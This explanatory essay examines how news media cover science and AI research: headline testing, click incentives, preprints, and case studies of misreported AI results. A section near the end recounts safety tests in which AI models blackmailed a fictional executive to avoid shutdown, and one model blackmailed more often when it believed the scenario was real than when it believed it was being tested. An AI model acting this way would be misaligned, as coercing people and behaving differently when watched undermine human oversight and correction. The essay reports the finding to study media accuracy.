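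On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of the formal language Lean, too long for any reporter or referee to read. But other people could run the checks, and the next day, after several had done so, the Lean community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

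The checkers could also independently confirm that the proof addressed the right statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's shared library before anyone had a proof.

The mistake in the Erdős announcement was about novelty, so Lean would not have caught it. Lean also cannot show how much of the work an AI did. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Reporters could quote that account but had no obvious way to test it.

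| What a reporter might ask | Erdős announcement, October 2025 | Riemann announcement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mathematics correct? | Probably, since it came from existing papers | Yes, as independent computer checks confirmed within a day |
| Is the result new? | No, as Bloom or the papers' dates would have shown | Yes, since mathematicians had known the problem was open for more than 160 years |
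| What did the AI do? | It searched the literature | It did much of the work, by Alpöge's account |

A reporter who waited one day before describing the Riemann hypothesis as proved had stronger evidence than peer review provides for most papers. A day would also have been enough for the Erdős story, because Bloom replied almost immediately. Most AI announcements outside mathematics are harder to check.

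### The argument over press releases and preprints

On December 3, 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, said it would propose that all the researchers it supports post preprints. The announcement revived the question of whether preprints make hype worse. According to NIH (2026), many manuscripts reach a journal late or never, and waiting for peer review can keep results from the public for months or years. Quinn (2026), in *NIH Plans to Require Grantees to Publish Preprints of Findings*, cites a report in *Nature* that researchers would have to post a paper by the time they submit it to a journal. NIH has not yet published the draft policy and will invite comments once it does.

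Elise Cutts thinks the policy would do more good than harm and doubts that it would lead to more hyped coverage. Cutts argues that most journalists find and report their stories by reading press releases, not papers, and that press releases are "literally advertisements" for the institutions that issue them. Cutts's example is from the 2000s, before preprints were common in biology, when journalists covered experiments that used lab-grown neurons to control computers and robots.

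The Cardiff studies support part of this argument. Every paper in them had passed peer review, yet a third or more of the university press releases from 2011 contained exaggerations. But the studies did not include preprints, so they cannot show whether coverage of unreviewed papers is worse.

Some AI stories also fit the argument badly. Berkeley's press release came too late to have shaped the first headlines about ten minutes of chatbot use. The Erdős claim began with social media posts, without a press release or a preprint. Universities can also issue press releases about preprints, which promote the findings to readers before any referee has seen the evidence.

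Other objections to the NIH plan have little to do with press coverage. Elizabeth Jacobs, a professor emerita at the University of Arizona and a founding member of the group Defend Public Health, called the plan "a terrible policy". According to Quinn, Jacobs wrote on Bluesky that in the life sciences, bad actors use preprints to give poor work "a veneer of legitimacy". Someone selling a useless treatment can cite a preprint to customers even if no journalist has covered it.

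Cutts sympathizes with this objection and does not claim to have answered it, since the argument about press releases concerns journalists. Cutts expects podcasters to spread bad claims however little evidence they have. But bad actors can already post preprints, and the new rule would apply only to researchers with NIH support. The rule's main risk may be indirect, because if unreviewed medical papers become routine, readers may find it harder to tell which ones to distrust.

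Some supporters also see problems. The blogger telescoper (2026), in *The NIH and Preprints*, welcomes the plan but expects a flood of low-quality AI-generated papers. The blogger would like researchers to set up "overlay journals", which review papers already on a preprint server, partly so that readers can see which have passed review. Marcum (2026), in *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints*, wants NIH to help pay for the servers and for networks of scientists who review preprints publicly. Marcum has leadership roles in two organizations that promote preprints and their review, so this is partly a request to fund allies. Still, public reviews would give a reporter on deadline something to consult besides the press release.

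## How clicks and advertising affect headlines

Many news sites earn advertising money each time someone opens a page, so a headline that attracts more readers brings in more income. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, is among those who accuse news outlets of misreporting AI to win clicks. Experiments show that a headline's wording affects how many people click, though usually not by much. In the experiment closest to testing Lipton's charge, writers who could earn a bonus for clicks left out more of the science but made no more outright errors. That experiment covered health and climate research, the others covered general news, and none focused on AI.

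### What a page view earns

Advertisers often pay by the impression, meaning one display of one advert, and websites quote the price per thousand. A story's advertising revenue is then:

revenue = views × adverts per page × price per thousand impressions ÷ 1,000

Suppose a headline is shown a million times and readers click on it 2% of the time, giving the story 20,000 views. If each page has four adverts and advertisers pay $5 per thousand impressions, the story earns 20,000 × 4 × $5 ÷ 1,000 = $400, or two cents a view. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which are for a hypothetical site that publishes 10,000 such stories a year. The increases of 2.3% and 25% match the results of two experiments described below.

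| Headline | Click rate | Views | Revenue from one story | Extra revenue in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00% | 20,000 | $400 | |
| 2.3% more clicks | 2.05% | 20,460 | $409 | $92,000 |
| 25% more clicks | 2.50% | 25,000 | $500 | $1,000,000 |

Nine dollars is negligible for a single story, but $92,000 a year could pay a reporter, so a large site may find it worthwhile to test headlines that differ very little. The yearly totals are upper limits, though, because a reader who clicks on the winning headline may then skip another story on the same site, leaving the site with no extra revenue.

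The same costs and revenue also give publishers a reason not to check stories. A reporter who costs $80,000 a year costs about $350 a working day, which is most of what the story earns. Calling experts about an AI preprint for another half day would cost about $175 and might not attract more readers. On these numbers, advertising gives a publisher a much stronger reason to skip the calls than to change one word of the headline.

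### Who writes headlines and how sites test them

Editors usually write the headlines. At Upworthy, a US site founded in 2012, editors commonly had to draft 25 for each story and then test the most promising, according to *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023). Upworthy became famous for clickbait headlines, which are written mainly to win clicks, often by withholding or exaggerating the content. In one early success, it changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This ...", and the video drew 17 million views.

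News sites compare headlines with A/B tests, which randomly assign readers different headlines for the same story. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) describe how the Washington Post did this with Chartbeat software. Each reader kept seeing the same version while the test ran. Once one headline was ahead with 95% confidence, the Post showed it to everyone. If there was no clear winner after 20 minutes, the Post used whichever version was leading.

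In the Upworthy headline tests that Robertson and colleagues analyzed, the average headline got about 52 clicks. With so few clicks, chance alone can easily put one headline 20% ahead of another that is equally good, so some headlines win by luck.

The tests also count only clicks, so the winning headline is certain to be accurate only if all the headlines the editors enter are accurate. If a headline that oversells the study wins, the editor has to decide whether to reject it despite its clicks.

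### How traffic figures affect newsroom decisions

In *The Traffic Factories*, Petre (2015) studied two newsrooms that used Chartbeat's software very differently. At Gawker Media, a network of popular blogs, a constantly updated screen called the Big Board displayed the stories with the most traffic. The company ranked its writers publicly by traffic and paid bonuses based on how many people visited each site. At the New York Times, managers limited reporters' access to traffic figures, and editors who used them seemed to do so mostly to support decisions they had already made.

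Gawker's writers found the pressure stressful, but most did not think it limited their editorial freedom. Some even took comfort in the numbers after online abuse from readers. Petre warns that once a newsroom displays a ranking, people can fixate on it even if their managers also judge them in other ways.

Gawker also tried assigning one writer at a time to chase traffic. Nieman Lab recounts that the editor A.J. Daulerio let the day's writer post almost anything likely to "make the little Chartbeat meter freak out", and suggested dancing cat videos. Angèle Christin, a sociologist who studies newsrooms, has defended a similar division of labor, arguing that clickbait can pay for serious reporting. A science reporter might benefit from that arrangement, because other posts would bring in the revenue.

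For *Web analytics in the workplace* (2015), Christin followed web journalists in New York and Paris for several years. Editors said they used live traffic figures to decide which stories to move up or down the homepage, and that they considered a writer's traffic when hiring and promoting. Several sites paid writers a share of the advertising revenue from their own articles, which gave those writers a personal stake in how many clicks they got.

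Some journalists cared about clicks for reasons other than money. Christin compared a US site with a French one and found that the French writers cared more about clicks, because they saw traffic as a sign of their influence on public debate, according to Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018). She had expected them to care less, since the French state heavily subsidizes the news media. The American editors felt responsible for their site's income, while their staff writers treated the numbers as a technical game. *Metrics at Work* (Christin, 2020), a book based on more than a hundred interviews, develops the comparison. A reporter covering AI with no financial interest in traffic might still want a preprint story to go viral.

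### Negative words and simple words

In 2021, Matias, Munger and colleagues gave other scientists access to the records of 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They explain in *The Upworthy Research Archive* (2021) that the site tested combinations of headline and image for every article it published. Robertson and colleagues analyzed 12,448 of the tests, which covered 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million impressions (displays of a headline). They used a standard word list to count positive and negative words.

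In a headline of typical length, about 15 words, each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, from the average of 1.39% to about 1.42%. Each positive word, such as "love", lowered the rate by about 1%.

Robertson and colleagues describe the effect of negative words on clicks as causal, which is only partly justified. Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so a real difference in clicks must have come from the headlines. But the editors wrote whole new headlines instead of swapping single words, so versions with more negative words probably differed in other ways too. The researchers adjusted for length and complexity but could not adjust for everything that makes a headline appealing.

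If the result applies to AI news, words like "damages" and "erode", which appeared in headlines about the ten-minute chatbot study, would attract a few more readers, while cheerful words about a breakthrough would lose some. But a negative headline can be accurate, and the researchers did not check the headlines against the stories. The effect also varied by emotion. Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, words associated with fear lowered it, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. The finding on fear may not apply to AI headlines, since the topics that Robertson and colleagues identified in the data included entertainment, government and parenting but not science or technology.

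Matias (2024) reported that Upworthy had probably not randomized 22% of its headline tests properly. The likely cause was a cache of web pages, which seems to have shown everybody the same headline for a while before switching to the next. Robertson's team repeated the analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a separate analysis of 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines, also found that negative emotion words attracted clicks, and its results held up too. Both papers used the same archive, however, so their agreement is weak evidence about readers of other sites.

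Shulman and colleagues scored headlines for simplicity, using measures such as how common the words were and how easy the sentence was to read. In 7,371 tests that the Washington Post ran in 2021 and 2022, simpler headlines got more clicks, but the relationship was very weak. The correlation between the gap in simplicity and the gap in click rate was 0.055, so simplicity accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in the click-rate gap. Simpler headlines also got more clicks at Upworthy, where the correlation was 0.022.

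The effect looked larger in a survey experiment with 524 people, who each picked the headline they would read from a list of ten. When the test headlines used simple wording, about 69% of participants chose one of them, compared with 44% when the wording was complex. Professional writers, including journalists, showed no such preference. Editors may therefore misjudge what their readers will click on, which is a good reason to test headlines.

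Longer headlines did better at Upworthy, and length made no clear difference at the Post, so neither site's data support the idea that a caveat such as "in a small study" puts readers off by making the headline longer. Jargon may slightly reduce clicks, but a caveat can be written in plain words.

### Whether clickbait attracts more clicks

In *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021) tested seven features that people associate with clickbait, including questions, lists, superlatives and words such as "this" and "why". In their first experiment, 149 people each saw eight headlines and could press a "read more" button. The headlines without clickbait got 84 clicks. Among the clickbait headlines, lists got the most clicks, with 77, and those with words such as "should" or "must" got the fewest, with 55. But the headlines were about different stories,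 so people may have preferred some topics to others.

The second experiment removed that problem by giving each of 249 people one of eight headlines for the same story about Iran's nuclear program. Molina and colleagues found no significant difference in clicks. But with about 31 people per headline, they could have detected only a very large effect, not one as small as Upworthy's. The plain headline was also fairly enticing, since it began with "Secret Deal".

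For the third study, the researchers collected the numbers of shares, likes and comments for 371 real headlines and sorted the headlines with four clickbait-detection programs. Under three of the programs' classifications, headlines with lists or words such as "this" or "why" got more engagement than headlines without clickbait. But all four programs agreed on only 47% of the headlines, so a finding that clickbait works may depend on which program was used to classify them. Shares also don't measure clicks, because people often share stories they have not opened.

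Readers may also have grown used to clickbait headlines. Penn State's *Clickbait headlines might not lure readers much, may confuse AI* gives this as one of the team's explanations for the results. Upworthy's click rates fell over the period of the tests, which is consistent with this explanation.

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, suggest why studies of headlines that withhold information disagree. Of the nine earlier results they list, three showed less interest in such headlines, two showed more, and four showed no clear difference. They suspected that the effect depends on how much a headline already gives away. They scored Upworthy headlines for concreteness, or how easily a reader can picture what the words describe. On their scale, "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62.

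In 8,977 tests of Upworthy headlines, more concrete headlines got more clicks when the alternatives were very vague, and vaguer headlines got more clicks when the alternatives were already concrete. The second case was much more common, at 51% of tests against 9% for the first. Even where the headlines were most concrete, being vaguer raised the predicted click rate only from 1.06% to 1.17%. Withholding information can therefore help, but the gain is modest and an editor can withhold too much. Upworthy's audience may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines.

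In the Cardiff studies, exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage, so press officers may overestimate how much exaggeration helps. Editors may likewise overestimate how much clickbait helps, in which case some misleading headlines do not earn their publishers more money.

### Whether chasing clicks makes science writing less accurate

In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) directly tested how click incentives affect accuracy. Serra-Garcia hired 149 freelance writers through the website Fiverr to summarize research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate for the general public. They wrote 595 summaries, each with a headline and about three sentences, from materials that included each study's abstract and press release.

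Each writer could earn a $5 bonus. One group earned it if a reader could answer questions about the research, another if a reader chose to read more, and the third if a reader expected the summary to be widely shared. Coders who did not know each writer's group then compared every statement with the source materials.

| | Bonus for informing | Bonus for clicks | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
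| Accurate statements per summary | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Statements that were not in the materials | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Summaries that described who or what the researchers studied | 48% | 39% | 34% |
| Readers who clicked for more | 20% | 25% | 24% |

The number of inaccurate statements was similar in all three groups, at 0.35 to 0.39 per summary. Writers who wanted clicks replaced details of the research with remarks that made it seem relevant, such as a promise that readers would learn how to sleep better. They also used many more exclamation marks.

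Readers could still get the wrong idea. People who saw only the summaries written for clicks scored 5.5 percentage points lower on the questions they were asked. They were also more likely to think that doctors officially recommended something, such as a particular diet, when the study had only suggested that it might help. A writer can mislead people this way without saying anything false, as Engadget did when it dropped the "if" from the warning about long-term chatbot use.

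The people who clicked read the source materials and learned much more, which made up for part of the loss, but 75% to 80% did not click. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a 2026 paper on teaching people to spot clickbait, cites a similar figure for news in general, with only 40% of readers going beyond the headline. Most people therefore miss details that appear only in the article.

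Newsrooms could do better than these freelancers, who were not journalists and had no reputation with readers to protect. They could also do worse, because the freelancers knew they were taking part in research, which may have made them careful. Serra-Garcia also examined real news headlines about the same studies and found that they too were rarely false but often included claims that were not in the materials. Since the materials included the press release, a writer who copied an exaggeration from it would have counted as accurate. The experiment therefore measures what click incentives add to the story, but not anything the press office had already added.

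### Advertising and subscriptions

In theory, subscriptions should reward accuracy more than advertising does, at least if subscribers notice when a story is wrong. A subscriber who pays $10 a month brings in $120 a year. If overselling AI studies drives that person away, the outlet needs 6,000 extra page views a year, at two cents each, to make up the loss.

Outlets that sell subscriptions want clicks too. The Washington Post, which has a paywall, started almost 9,000 headline tests in 21 months. A subscriber who rarely finds anything to read may cancel, and a striking headline may bring in somebody who later subscribes. Most subscription outlets also carry adverts.

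Petre's two newsrooms fit the theory, since the New York Times had a paywall and was much less concerned with traffic than Gawker was. But the Times was also far older and had built its reputation before the web, so either difference could explain its attitude. Christin's French writers suggest that journalists may keep caring about clicks even after the commercial pressure eases.

Neither Petre nor Christin measured accuracy. Petre called for content analysis, in which researchers code a sample of texts by fixed rules, to find out whether traffic figures change what newsrooms publish. A good test of the business model would compare how the same outlets covered research before and after they introduced a paywall. Serra-Garcia's experiment is useful evidence about accuracy, but it varied individual writers' bonuses and did not involve subscriptions. It is plausible that subscriptions make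 science news more accurate, but the support for this is mostly theoretical.

### Search summaries and the value of being first

Publishers also depend on technology companies to send them readers. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias recount how Upworthy and its imitators relied heavily on vague headlines until Facebook changed its algorithm to show people fewer of them. Search engines now often answer a question with an AI-written summary above the links. Readers satisfied with the summary don't open the story, so the publisher earns no advertising money from them.

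Suppose half of the 20,000 views in the earlier example came from search, and a third of those readers stop clicking through. The story's revenue falls from $400 to about $333. Each view still earns two cents, so a sharper headline is no more valuable than before. But the publisher has less money for reporting and may try to replace the lost readers through social media, where its headlines compete with other posts. It could also put more effort into winning subscribers, which might lead it to tone down its headlines.

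A news outlet could also cut its science desk. A specialist who reads the paper and calls other researchers spends longer on a story than a general reporter who works from the press release, but the outlet earns the same from advertising on either story. Losing the specialist would make exaggeration harder to catch, even if nobody in the newsroom wanted more of it.

Newsrooms are also under pressure to publish quickly. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says that "the system rewards what's new to the marketplace" and that being even a day late can hurt a story. Porto thinks newsrooms under financial strain struggle to pay for deeper reporting, so they seldom go back to check whether an AI product worked. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute sees a tendency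 to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, says journalists swarm around whatever fills their own social media feeds, a habit that has little to do with revenue.

These opinions come from experienced observers but are not backed by traffic figures. They suggest that in AI news, the timing of a story may matter more than the wording of its headline. One day was enough to expose the false Erdős claim and to confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But if a story gets most of its views on the first day, an outlet that waits loses much of its $400, while one that publishes immediately earns most of it before correcting the story.

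## How accurate news coverage of AI research is

Researchers know much more about the tone of AI news than about its accuracy. Critics have documented serious mistakes since at least 2017, but they chose their examples because the stories were bad. Studies that sampled articles by fixed rules have found less hype than the critics describe, at least in leading US newspapers. Most of those studies recorded whether a story was positive or negative about AI but did not check it against the research.

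### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

Zachary Lipton (2017), then finishing a doctorate in machine learning, argued in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* that few journalists understood the technology and few academics wanted to explain it, which left the field to "charlatans". He based this on his own experience. He had blogged for the data science site KDnuggets, where articles about deep learning drew roughly ten times as many readers as other topics, and educated strangers kept asking him about the Singularity, a predicted moment when machines outgrow human understanding. He criticized one Vanity Fair article and promised a fuller analysis of the press, but did not sample or count any stories.

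The best-known example dates from the same year. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots at Facebook to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each bot earned points for the items it obtained, based on its own hidden values for them. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against another bot to score more points.

The bots' points depended only on the deal, so nothing rewarded them for sticking to English. When the researchers let both bots keep learning, the language drifted into repetitive fragments such as "balls have zero to me to me". They fixed the problem by freezing one bot and regularly retraining the other on the human conversations. The paper mentions this drift only in passing.

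Six weeks after the paper appeared, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down chatbots that had invented their own language. The UK's Sun asked "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). Lipton told The Register that such programs were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, publicly criticized the coverage on July 31, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* (2017). The Hindu still ran a news agency's version the next day, and its readers' editor later used it as an example of a dystopian story with no basis in fact.

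Pacheco's *Media Representation of Artificial Intelligence* analyzes 17 English-language stories about the episode. More than half came out on July 31 or August 1. About a third paired a balanced article with a sensational headline, including a careful BBC report headlined "The 'creepy Facebook AI' story". Pacheco concludes that the mainstream media tend to sensationalize AI, but that is too broad a conclusion to draw from 17 stories about an episode already notorious for bad coverage.

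Even the corrections contained mistakes. The Register wrote that the researchers had fixed a software bug, but the bots were doing what their training rewarded. Pacheco describes the model as a GPT, though the paper used an older kind of network. Pacheco also writes that the bots "realized" that simpler language would let them finish more deals, a claim that does not appear in the paper.

The paper itself contained one alarming sentence, that the bots had "*learnt to deceive* without any explicit human design". The researchers meant that a bot sometimes pretended to want a worthless item so that it could give it up later. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, warns that the public hears words such as "learn", "read" and "predict" as claims about thought, while language researchers have used them as technical terms for decades.

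### A robot hand and eighteen pitfalls

In *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, a 2019 article for The Gradient, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed three results from the preceding weeks that leading outlets had reported misleadingly. One involved a robot hand that OpenAI had trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm from 1992 worked out which faces to turn, and the neural networks learned only how to move the fingers, but many people came away thinking that the system had taught itself to solve the puzzle. The cube contained Bluetooth sensors, and the hand solved at most 20% of fully scrambled cubes.

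The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's researchers said they had not "explicitly programmed" the machine to solve the puzzle. It later published a correction explaining that the researchers had focused on physical manipulation. Marcus blamed OpenAI too, for a video and blog post that encouraged the misunderstanding.

The other two cases were an Economist interview with OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, and claims that a neural network could solve a famous physics problem 100 million times faster than usual. The Economist called GPT-2's answers unedited, although a journalist had picked each one from five attempts. An economist who had praised the interview on Twitter later posted a correction, but people shared the original tweet about 75 times as often. Marcus suspected that corrections to news stories reach similarly few readers, though one pair of tweets is not enough to show that.

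Marcus's three examples from a few weeks show that misleading stories were easy to find, but not how common they were, because he did not say how many accurate stories appeared in the same weeks. He also had a professional stake in the argument, since he had just co-written a book about the weaknesses of deep learning and founded a company.

Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) read more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat to compile *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, as they explain in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. The pitfalls include illustrating software with pictures of robots, reusing a company's promotional language, treating a product's developers as neutral experts, and leaving the limitations until the end of the article.

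Researchers found 19 problems in a 2019 New York Times feature about Bakpax, a tool for grading homework. The article claimed that the grader "teaches itself how to score", but it compared students' answers with correct answers that someone had entered. The article also cited research as evidence that machine-learning tutors outperform human ones, but the study never mentions machine learning.

A CNN story that year reported that AI might diagnose disease as well as specialists do. The review it covered had found that fewer than 1% of papers on these tools followed sound reporting practices. Near the end, CNN quoted an expert who thought the real story was that "the general standard of evaluating performance of AI is shoddy".

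These are convincing criticisms of particular articles, and the checklist is useful for editors. But Kapoor and Narayanan do not explain how they chose the 50 articles or say how many contained each pitfall, and a few of their examples come from other outlets. Some of the pitfalls are also matters of opinion. They object to journalists calling AI systems black boxes, for instance, but many AI researchers use the same description. Every pitfall on the list is a way of hyping or misdescribing AI, so the list could not have identified articles that understated what AI could do.

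### What "91% accurate" meant

Some errors in news coverage start with a number in the paper. Eric Siegel, a former computer science professor, gives an example in Scientific American's *The Media's Coverage of AI is Bogus*. In 2018, Stanford researchers reported that a program could distinguish gay men from straight men in photographs with 91% accuracy. Newsweek told readers that AI "can now tell whether you are gay or straight" from a picture.

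When the program was given two men, one gay and one straight, it gave the gay man the higher score 91% of the time. This measure, called the AUC (area under the curve), shows how well a program ranks people. Ranking such a pair is easier than judging one man at a time, which is what a program would have to do outside the laboratory. It would then need a cutoff score, and its mistakes would depend on the cutoff and on the share of the men who are gay.

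With a cutoff set to identify two thirds of gay men, a program with an AUC of 91% would also wrongly flag about one in fourteen straight men, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. The table applies those rates to 1,000 men. One row uses the Stanford paper's estimate that about 7% of men are gay, and the other two are for comparison.

| Share of men who are gay | Gay men correctly flagged | Straight men wrongly flagged | Share of flagged men who are straight |
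|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 333 of 500 | 36 of 500 | 10% |
| 7% | 47 of 70 | 66 of 930 | 59% |
| 1% | 7 of 10 | 71 of 990 | 91% |

If 7% of men are gay, which is a realistic rate, most of the men the program flagged would be straight. This matches Siegel's statement that such a prediction would be wrong more than half the time. The program wrongly flags the same proportion of straight men in every row, but when gay men are rare, those mistakes outnumber the gay men it correctly flags.

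Ordinary accuracy, the share of all 1,000 men the program classified correctly, would also hide the problem. In the middle row, it happens to be 91% too. A program that called every man straight would have a higher accuracy, 93%, without identifying any gay men.

Siegel accuses researchers of misusing the word "accuracy" to get publicity, and lists similar claims about predicting psychosis, crime and bestselling books. The Stanford researchers were partly responsible for Newsweek's mistake, whatever they intended, because their summary used the word. A reporter could have avoided the mistake by asking how many of the program's flags would be wrong. The same question applies to any AI test for something rare, including most diseases.

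### What systematic studies found

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) report a content analysis of 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. They included every article from July 2021 to June 2022 that met their criteria, rather than picking out bad ones. Three graduate students coded the articles, with generally high agreement.

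The researchers found hype, meaning grandiose expectations such as comparisons of AI to fire or electricity, in only a small number of articles, usually in one or two sentences linked to someone in the industry. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common, though most articles contained neither hype nor such complaints. More than half mentioned technical shortcomings, and only five raised the possibility of mass job losses.

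Coverage leaned positive overall, with benefits dominating in 46% of articles and costs in 37%. Much of this lean came from the Wall Street Journal, where benefits dominated in 58% of articles, compared with 38% at the New York Times and 29% at the Washington Post.

Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether each article cited people who had a stake in the product it discussed, including university researchers who had worked on it.

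| People the article cited | Articles | Mostly costs | Neither | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 21% | 8% | 71% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| No invested people | 41 | 71% | 17% | 12% |

Consulting an outside expert may make a story more critical, but the three groups of articles probably covered different subjects. A reporter writing about a new product will naturally call its maker, while one writing about police surveillance may have no product to ask about. The last group also includes articles that cited nobody.

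Some reporters were critical without citing independent sources. Among New York Times articles that cited only people with a vested interest, 38% focused mainly on drawbacks, because the journalists voiced their own doubts. The share at the Wall Street Journal was 7%.

Earlier studies found more deference to industry. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of UK news in which nearly 60% of AI articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. These results are compatible with those of Vicsek and colleagues, since coverage can be friendly to business without predicting a revolution. The articles they studied also leaned positive and often quoted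 companies.

In a *Digital Journalism* study, João Magalhães and Rik Smit extended the comparison to other countries and past the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. They examined the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the papers did not simply amplify hype. Reporters presented AI as unavoidable but its consequences as uncertain, and all three papers compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães nevertheless thinks that journalists served big technology companies by making AI seem inevitable and neglecting people who want to resist it.

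Ranieri was more critical of Folha in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 104 articles from that newspaper and its rival O Globo. Ranieri judged the coverage superficial and unquestioning, with little diversity of opinion. Both studies may be right, since a newspaper can report a dramatic conflict over AI and still explain it poorly. But their disagreement shows how much an assessment of coverage depends on what the researcher looks for.

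The largest recent study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), used two language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were the most likely to have a moral about caution, with words such as "risk", "greed" and "skepticism".

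North American news is more negative in general, however. About 33% of its AI stories were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. Among 4,000 articles that matched the search terms but were not mainly about AI, 41% of the North American ones were negative, compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere. North American outlets were therefore less negative about AI than about other subjects. The gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions was 15 percentage points, and it fell to 5 once Piper and Pearman took negative sentiment into account.

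The two models often chose different keywords for the same morals, though human raters found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant. The sample also ends in September 2024, so it excludes newspaper coverage of the series of AI results in mathematics in 2026.

How much hype a study finds depends on how it defines hype. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), which covers science news in general, also used a language model to classify articles. It found a "breakthrough, hype or novelty" theme in 87% of positive articles and a theme of caution or uncertainty in nearly all articles, so by that standard most positive articles were both hyped and cautious. Vicsek and colleagues counted only extravagant expectations as hype, so an article that simply called a result new would not have qualified.

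### The blackmail test

Coverage of one AI safety experiment shows how an accurate story can still leave a false impression. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a report on tests of 16 models from several companies. In one test, each model managed email at a fictional firm. The messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers tested whether the model would threaten to expose him.

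Most of the models Anthropic tested resorted to blackmail in a majority of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, but Anthropic had deliberately given them few other ways to avoid being shut down. The company said it knew of no such behavior in real use.

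TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail". Fortune's headline gave an "up to 96% blackmail rate" for models whose goals or existence were under threat. A month earlier, when Anthropic described a similar test of Claude Opus 4 alone, the BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The article explained that the company in the test was fictional and that the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement.

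These headlines are much closer to the research than the ones about Facebook's chatbots. The models did write the threats, and 96% is a real figure. But the headlines leave out the setting. The test measured how often models chose blackmail in a scenario designed to elicit it, and a reader could easily take "will resort to blackmail" as a prediction about the chatbot on their phone. The 96% is not a rate for ordinary use, just as the 91% in the Stanford study is not a rate for men in general.

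Dismissing the result as role-play would also be a mistake. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. A model's statements about its beliefs may be unreliable, but the difference is some reason to worry that tests understate the problem. A good headline could have been as short as "AI models choose blackmail in staged test".

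### Whether reporters understate AI progress

Nielsen reports that many computer scientists and technologists privately complain that news coverage of AI is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Studies of the coverage's tone mostly don't support this complaint. Stories about killer robots are hostile to AI, but they also exaggerate what it can do.

There is better evidence for the narrower complaint that journalists and their critics were slow to see how fast AI was improving. Vicsek and colleagues' sample ends in June 2022, five months before the launch of ChatGPT. In it, leading newspapers dwelt on AI's limitations and sometimes advised readers to lower their expectations. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and usually to be criticized. Vicsek and colleagues note that a focus on present problems can suggest to readers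 that the future will be much the same, but that expectation soon proved wrong.

The critics made similar misjudgments. In a checklist published on September 30, 2022, Kapoor and Narayanan cited a 2021 New York Times prediction that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational" as an example of an unjustified claim. ChatGPT came out two months later. They were right to object to a prediction made without evidence, but the prediction was correct. In 2019, Marcus wrote that machines able to hold natural conversations without human help were still a long way off. His forecast was poor, but that does not affect his account of the Rubik's cube.

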